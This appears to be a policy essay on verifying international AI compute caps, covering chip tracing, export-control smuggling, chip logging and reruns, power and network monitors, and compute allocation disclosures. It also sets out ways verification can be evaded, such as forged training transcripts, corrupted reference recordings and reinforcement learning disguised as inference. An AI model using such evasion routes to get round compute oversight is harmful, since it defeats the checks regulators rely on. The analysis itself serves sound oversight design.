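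Electricity records are another clue, because data centres draw power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also have steady loads. At 10 MW, investigators would have to sort through an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide. At 0.1 MW, there are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the company's records.

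Whistleblowers can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. They may also know what the chips are running, which photographs and electricity bills cannot show. But a small site has fewer employees who might come forward.

The largest known AI data centres are far above the satellite detection limit. Epoch AI lists five that draw between 636 and 1,246 MW, so a regulator could easily find the sites where leading companies now train their biggest models. Whether satellites can find a potential violator depends on the level of the cap. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed cap total training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^27, a site with 10,000 H100s would need almost nine years to break the cap, so the regulator would not need to find it. Under the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose, the same site would need three days, and a site a tenth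 of its size would need a month. A low cap therefore means that the regulator has to look for many more sites. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, a regulator may have to lower the cap to a level it can no longer enforce.

Public sources reveal a good deal about who owns chips but much less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which located facilities that house 15% of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to their owners. The 15% is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* originally put the share at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, all at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's newer list alone hold about 4.9 million.

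Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. A cluster that size would give a violator ample compute, since a million H100s at Meta's utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Hiding that many chips in one place would be very hard, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

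### How well export controls have traced chips

American export controls have tested how traceable chips are in practice, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner reports an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar figure of 466,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Because many of these were newer and faster models, Epoch AI converts the total to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute.

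Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legitimate channels, and scaled that total up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each seemed to handle. The results overlapped, but the first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This uncertainty is evidence that nobody has a working inventory of the chips.

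Enforcement of chip export controls has grown since they began. US authorities hid tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

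These losses don't show that a compute cap would fail as badly. The export regime did not track every chip, and Chinese law doesn't forbid dealers to sell smuggled ones, so the authorities there had little reason to help. A treaty that included China would require its government to look for smuggled chips. But the smuggling undermines the assumption that tracing a chip to its buyer is nearly as good as finding it, because a buyer can appear in the sales records long after it has passed the chips on.

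Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the best-known example of this problem. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. If they were all in one hidden data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could storage, transit or lawful resale, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Megaspeed diverted has a lower bound of zero.

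The investigation has been slow. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described its history in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

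The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). True or not, the allegations point to a weakness in the evidence, because the count of 86,000 came from the company that had sold the chips. A regulator that relied on sellers to audit their customers would have the same problem. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

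On November 23, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, which means they need a licence for American exports and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country was still investigating whether the company had broken its laws. Singapore had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because it had no basis to prosecute.

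Export officials could blacklist Megaspeed without finding the missing chips, but a regulator trying to show that a developer had broken a compute cap would have to find the chips and then establish what they had been running.

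## Checking what known chips are used for

Finding 20,000 AI chips in a data centre does not show that their owner has broken a compute cap, because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference). The owner can switch between the two by loading different software. A regulator therefore has to find out what the chips computed, usually from an owner that wants to keep its code, data and models secret.

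Cloud providers can partly determine what the chips they rent out are used for. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, non-confidential information that providers largely already have can show whether a customer is running large-scale training or inference. This does not help with developers that own their chips, and a foreign government may refuse to let a regulator see the data. Most research on this problem therefore assumes that the chips' owner might lie.

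### Logging, declaring and rerunning

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme on which later proposals build. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has four steps:

1. The chip keeps a log. During training, each chip holds a share of the model's parameters, or weights, in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies that share to storage. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy, and keeps it where the owner can't edit it. The moments have to be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.
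2. The owner declares its training runs. For each run, it keeps a transcript of the settings, the training data in order, and the checkpoints (full copies of the model) saved along the way. At first it gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one account without revealing the contents.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
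4. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared training. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints, start from the first, train on the declared data for that stretch, and compare the result with the second. Small differences between chips make an exact match impossible, so they accept a close one. This happens on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

The regulator can calculate the training compute from the number of parameters and tokens in a transcript that passes. This addresses a weakness of comparing two declared estimates, which still agree if a developer understates its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer would also have to produce a transcript that led to the weights in the logs. If it refused, inspectors could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

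### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the prohibited run. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For a run lasting a year, the formula reduces to:

inspections per year = log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − share of chips in the run × chance of a recent snapshot)

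A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000, that is 4% of them, and each has a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip would therefore reveal the run 3.8% of the time, and 60 inspections a year would miss it only about one time in ten. Shavit's figures for other cases show how fast the work grows as runs get smaller:

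| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner with 1,000 H100s | Owner with 100,000 | Owner with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates how many inspectors the scheme would need. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year to catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With that cap and a world stock of 20 million H100s, the same formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year, or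 1,500 inspectors.

These numbers apply only to runs at least twice as large as the cap. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped while the run was still legal. To catch every run that exceeds the cap, inspectors would have to sample as if the cap were half as high, which doubles the work.

### What rerunning cannot yet prove

A successful rerun shows that the declared recipe produces the logged weights, but the owner might have trained the model in another way and written a false transcript afterwards. Researchers have found false transcripts that pass earlier versions of the test. Shavit's task is harder, because the owner knows the true transcript and might use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit leaves the design of a provably secure test to future work.

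One partial remedy is to make the owner commit to its data and settings before training starts, when nobody yet knows which weights the chip will log. This suits pre-training, where the developer can fix the data in advance. How to apply it to reinforcement learning is much less clear, because the model generates training data during training.

The firmware also can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until someone finds a way to do so. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Owners would have to pause chips, store checkpoints of several terabytes each and rerun samples. Shavit does not estimate the total overhead, but expects owners to accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

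### Monitoring from outside the chip

Inspectors may not need to reconstruct every workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors can verify 95% of the chip-hours, the rest could supply about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is far below a cap of 10^26 but six times a cap of 10^24.

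Restricting the connections between chips could rule out some violations without access to code. Thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas chips that answer text requests send very little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them, and watch the cables with cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon. But the restriction could obstruct lawful work with images and video, and better methods of training across slow connections would make it less effective.

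Power use could also reveal what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a determined government, but suggest that inspectors could briefly review the code, record the power draw of the approved work, and afterwards check only that the chip's power draw still matches the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a prototype with a Rogowski coil, a loop placed around a cable to measure its current. Using 23.4 hours of recordings, Kimpson fitted a model only to permitted work (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three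 seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each chip in a 20,000-chip cluster had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 55,000 false alarms a day, so they would probably have to look for alarms from many chips at once. A corrupt reference recording is a greater danger. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors record the "permitted" work, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would still have to supervise the recording closely.

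Two other designs put a monitoring device beside the chip. One is a secure processor that checks whether the chip's memory matches its declared work. It sits inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The other is a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips for later analysis. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an architecture that uses taps and would not need chips that both sides trust.

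Rival governments also have to trust whichever device they choose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore covers the mutual verification of hardware and code as its own topic, and separately covers how certain the verifying side needs to be.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools into six layers: security features inside the chip, network taps, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so an owner that defeated one would still face the others. The layers would apply only to operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

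| Method | Current state | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents exist | Little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work |
| Slow connections between pods | Network equipment exists | Scher and Thiergart expect minor changes |
| Security features in chips | Some are already common | Defences against governments with physical access to the chips |
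| Power sensors | Laboratory prototype by Kimpson | Trustworthy reference recordings and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Early designs | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart, then fitting it to existing chips |
| Rerunning declared training | Research methods | Clusters that both sides trust, and tests that catch false transcripts |

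Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of these tools still needed years of work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more optimistic in 2025, and listed the allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify then or soon. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools were still not ready. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and better tools would allow them to reopen.

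According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tests the equipment by trying to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Several of these methods depend on telling training from inference, and the distinction is becoming less useful. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute in later stages, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts through inference, which can take most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

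A monitor that correctly reports "inference" on 95% of a company's chips therefore doesn't show that those chips are serving customers. They could be generating a new model's attempts at training tasks while the other 5% update its weights. Slow connections between the two groups of chips might not prevent this, because the attempts are mostly text and need little bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that any one of three stricter measures would probably slow training substantially with today's algorithms. Verifiers could match more than 95% of the computation on inference servers to declared requests, wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, or rerun outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden data. The post reported no known prototype that reached these levels, but a later addition said that developing such measures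 at short notice seemed feasible.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of rising inference compute on AI governance depend crucially on whether companies use it for customers or for training inside the lab. A regulator would need to know the purpose of the work as well as its type.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only permitted models, which would support a complete pause, and checking that training stays within a limit. A compute cap needs the second check, which is more demanding but lets some training continue.

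### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

A compute allocation cap applies to compute according to its purpose. It covers everything a company does to make its models more capable, including training, experiments and data generation. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that limiting only training runs would let better algorithms accumulate unused, and that progress could jump once a regulator approved the next large run. A cap on all research compute would also slow improvements in algorithms.

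Under Lifland's proposal, companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and third-party auditors would check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that no other compute exists. Lifland thinks many safeguard rules need these audits too. For example, if a qualitative safety standard required a company to monitor its models, the company could switch off the monitoring on chips that nobody was checking.

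Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure:

1. The company logs every workload: who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with which model and data. The log also records whether the output feeds into training, and links each AI agent to the research jobs it started. The company keeps transcripts of conversations unless a customer's contract forbids it.
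2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and classifies each job as capabilities work or not. AI tools and staff share the classification. The company also estimates its idle compute.
3. It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, conversion ratios, likely errors, and descriptions of a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
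4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion in the second step can change the result. Suppose a company does its research on 10,000 new chips and serves customers with 30,000 H100s. Research takes 57% of its compute if each new chip counts as four H100s, but 50% if each counts as three. Chips differ in how well they handle different tasks, so either ratio could be defensible.

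Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosures with an invented company before and after it reallocates its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
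| Idle | 7% | 7% |

An allocation cap limits the proportion of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, so the permitted amount of research grows with the company's total compute. In the AI Futures Project's blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. Under that cap, a company with a million H100s could still perform 10^26 operations of capabilities work every three weeks, at the utilisation Meta achieved. A regulator would also have to limit the number of chips to hold the total down.

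### The 6% error estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think the four steps alone are robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to game the figures. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the cap. The 6% figure is a forecast, not the result of a trial audit, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

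For the estimate to hold, auditors would have to limit two problems that can arise without anyone explicitly lying. A company could have research done on compute outside its own logs, or it could misclassify capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability.

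An error of 6% matters more under a strict cap. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. To be sure that the true share was at most 15%, a regulator would have to require a reported share of at most 9%.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Although the allocation is a number, someone has to judge each project to calculate it. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, including work that also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning could help researchers notice deception, but it could also help them train a better reasoner, so it counts as capabilities work. Applying the definition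 strictly would discourage some useful safety research, but auditors who applied it leniently would leave a loophole.

Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the other categories for work with large effects on capabilities. An auditor would then have to judge which effects count as large, often before anyone knew the results of the research.

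Publishing 30 sampled projects would help outsiders catch errors. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the proportion were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. But readers would have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes shifting resources away from risky automated AI research only after a threshold is exceeded. With a conditional cap like this, the regulator would also have to decide whether the threshold had been passed before it could start counting compute.

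### Publication in place of judgement

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to regulate compute use without auditors having to judge what counts as safety research. Companies would have to use minimum shares of their compute for serving customers (for example, 70%) and for "transparent" safety work (for example, 25%). Auditors would check that companies had published all the code and outputs from the safety work, with limited exceptions. Companies could still use the 25% to make their models more capable, but they would be giving the results to their competitors, and outsiders could easily spot a blatant violation.

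This lets auditors check whether a job ran on the declared chips and whether its code and outputs are public, which is easier than judging a project's purpose. All other work, including any secret capabilities research, would have to fit within the remaining 5%, so auditors would not need to classify it either.

The exceptions still require judgement, because some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon, could be dangerous to publish, and someone would have to decide which results to withhold. The rule also discourages capabilities research without forbidding it. A company might accept the loss of secrecy if it could use a discovery faster than its rivals, and published advances would also reach foreign developers. Lifland warns of a similar problem with unused algorithms, which could spread or be stolen. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure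 how capable models were becoming and adjust the two minimums in response, so the regime would still depend partly on evaluations.

*Total research transparency would be nice* argues that all AI research should be open because this would make rules easier to write and enforce. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* includes that option, which would keep little more than model weights and much of the training data secret. It also offers a filtered version, in which researchers and their computers stay inside a secure boundary, American and Chinese auditors have access, and partially redacted reports may leave. The two governments would have to agree on what to redact.

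## Whether staying under a compute cap shows that a model is safe

A regulator could measure the compute used in a training run perfectly and still learn little about how dangerous the model is. If inspectors confirm that a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, they know that it kept to a cap of 10^26, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon, which is what legislators care about. A cap protects the public only if training compute predicts how dangerous a model is well enough.

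The argument that staying under a compute cap shows a model is safe relies on compute predicting capability and capability predicting risk. Researchers have measured the relation between compute and capability many times. The relation between capability and risk depends much more on who uses the model and for what.

### The case for compute as a proxy

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and the loss measures its errors. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers add compute and data. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly reached lower loss.

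Useful abilities follow compute less closely. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. This matters because regulators often worry about particular tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

The relation between compute and capability looks stronger over several years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the time horizon measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and derive that time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Under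 that assumption, a cap would also slow progress in algorithms. But their model excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development through better software alone.

Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does, but prefer compute because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. They also argue that limits on compute are hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This relationship holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, and most objections concern what happens when developers change them.

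### Better models from less compute

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab. It argues that compute doesn't determine capability and that capability doesn't determine risk. One of its examples is that Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, performed worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's size is only one factor in its training compute. Training compute is usually estimated as proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so Llama-3 8B would have used as much compute as Falcon 180B if Meta had trained it on 22.5 times as much text as Falcon.

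According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. A cap between the two amounts of compute would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the difference to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

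Distillation can also give a small model abilities that took far more compute to create. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If regulators don't count the teacher's training, such a model falls far below a cap that its teacher might have broken. But if nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distilling existing models doesn't raise the best result that 10^25 FLOP can give. A cap that bound every developer would therefore gradually make distillation less useful, although models trained before the cap could still serve as teachers.

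A training cap also doesn't limit how much compute a model uses to answer a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around the scale of pre-training lose their effectiveness as companies turn to models that reason at length in use. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that this computing doesn't need the large, centralised data centres that pre-training does. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, so a model pre-trained at a cap of 10^26 could match one pre-trained with 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27.

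Even if compute predicted capability exactly, Cohere's second objection would remain, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. President Biden's executive order partly recognised this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for models in general. A general cap of 10^26 would therefore allow a biological model trained with a thousand times the compute that triggered reporting under the order.

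### How fast a fixed cap loosens

As algorithmic efficiency rises, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models each year. Regulators need to know how fast this happens, but researchers disagree widely about the rate.

The newest pooled estimate of efficiency gains comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). For pre-training, it uses a study of models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. For running models, it estimates a gain of 3.2 times a year after allowing for better hardware (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about 3 times a year, based on falling prices for open models.

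Estimates based on recent models are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. It found efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year and forecast a gain of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 times a year using a similar direct comparison, but calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's best guess is also 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

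The table applies four of these rates to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It shows how much compute a developer would need with today's methods to match a model trained at the cap in a later year. The last column converts the gain into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The conversion uses a figure from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which implies that tripling compute adds about 7 points.

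| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | ECI points gained in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 9 |
| 3 times (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 21 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 | 45 |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^29 | 58 |

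In September 2026, only 4 points separated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162) from its successor, GPT-6 Astra (166). At a rate of 3 times a year, developers under a fixed cap would gain more than 4 points every year. At 10 times a year, they would gain almost 16.

The high rates probably overstate what a capped developer would gain. MIRI measures how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first. A cap would also stop developers from getting growing returns by running existing methods at a larger scale, though they could still invent new ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that 88% of the efficiency gains it measured from 2012 to 2023 came from methods that help more as runs get larger, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The remaining improvements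 multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6 in eleven years.

Epoch AI doubts that this explains everything, because capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. It suspects that better training data caused much of the improvement. It also points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23.

The pace may also have increased recently. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure of about two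 fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

For a rough estimate of what this could mean for a cap, suppose training compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which together have the effect of 12 times as much compute each year. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, doubling the pace requires a yearly factor of 12², or 144. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow 36-fold. If efficiency was instead growing by METR's lower figure of 1.4 times a year, it would have to grow about 8-fold.

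### Compute as a first filter

In response to these objections, Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only as a first filter and basing safeguards on capability tests and risk assessments. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for the same two stages. Without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, and many start-ups couldn't afford them.

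This is a good defence of a threshold, but it doesn't apply to a cap. If a threshold picks out a harmless model, the tests will clear it, whereas a cap forbids the model before anyone can test it. Both rules also miss dangerous models trained with less compute than the limit. Transformer suggests also requiring evaluations of any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold, as versions of California's SB 1047 did. But someone would first have to identify those smaller models, which would bring back part of the testing burden.

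A regulator could also combine a compute cap with tests, requiring an evaluation of every model under the cap that seemed capable enough to need one. It would no longer have to treat compliance with the cap as evidence of safety, but it would have to judge the test results.

### Resetting the number

Regulators could also change the number as technology improves. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and evidence about efficiency.

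Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but regulators may want to raise it if society has learned to defend itself against a capability, or if they have too few staff to assess every model above it. The workload is hard to forecast. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would have crossed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

A compute threshold can differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on its goal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026 to mark the same level of capability as in June 2024, when it adopted the AI Act. Erben and colleagues' figure of 10^26 FLOP is over 150 times higher because it is meant to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

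A regulator that wanted a compute cap to hold capability constant would have to estimate how fast training efficiency improves. Over two years, it would have to lower a cap of 10^26 operations to about 10^25 if efficiency tripled each year, or to 10^24 if it rose tenfold each year. Companies would have an incentive to argue for the slower rate. If the regulator reviewed the cap twice a year, the effective compute allowed under it would grow between reviews by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 3.2 at the faster one.

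Erben and colleagues also consider linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would be circular for a cap, because the cap limits the largest lawful run. Heim and Koessler discuss regulating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute tracks risk better but is much harder to measure, and a regulator would need a separate estimate for each developer because some have better algorithms and data than others.

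Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, thinks in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that neither raising a compute threshold nor leaving it fixed works. Companies already try to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason. If regulators raise the threshold as the largest models grow, it will cover only the biggest companies, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities soon afterwards. If they leave it at 10^26, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

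The remaining option for a compute cap is to keep lowering it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this can't continue forever, because compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, a lower cap would make violations harder to detect. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. If training became 10 times more efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model in 2027 with 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take about four weeks at rated speed on a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, the same cluster would need almost three years.

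### Progress that builds up during a delay

Raising or lifting a cap could let companies suddenly use algorithms that had gone unused, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Suppose a regulator delays a company's next run of 10^26 FLOP for two years, while the company's researchers use smaller experiments to make their methods three times as efficient each year. The model trained after the delay would benefit from a ninefold gain at once, worth about 14 ECI points. Without the delay, the company would probably have released several models during those two years, and outsiders could have tested and adapted to each.

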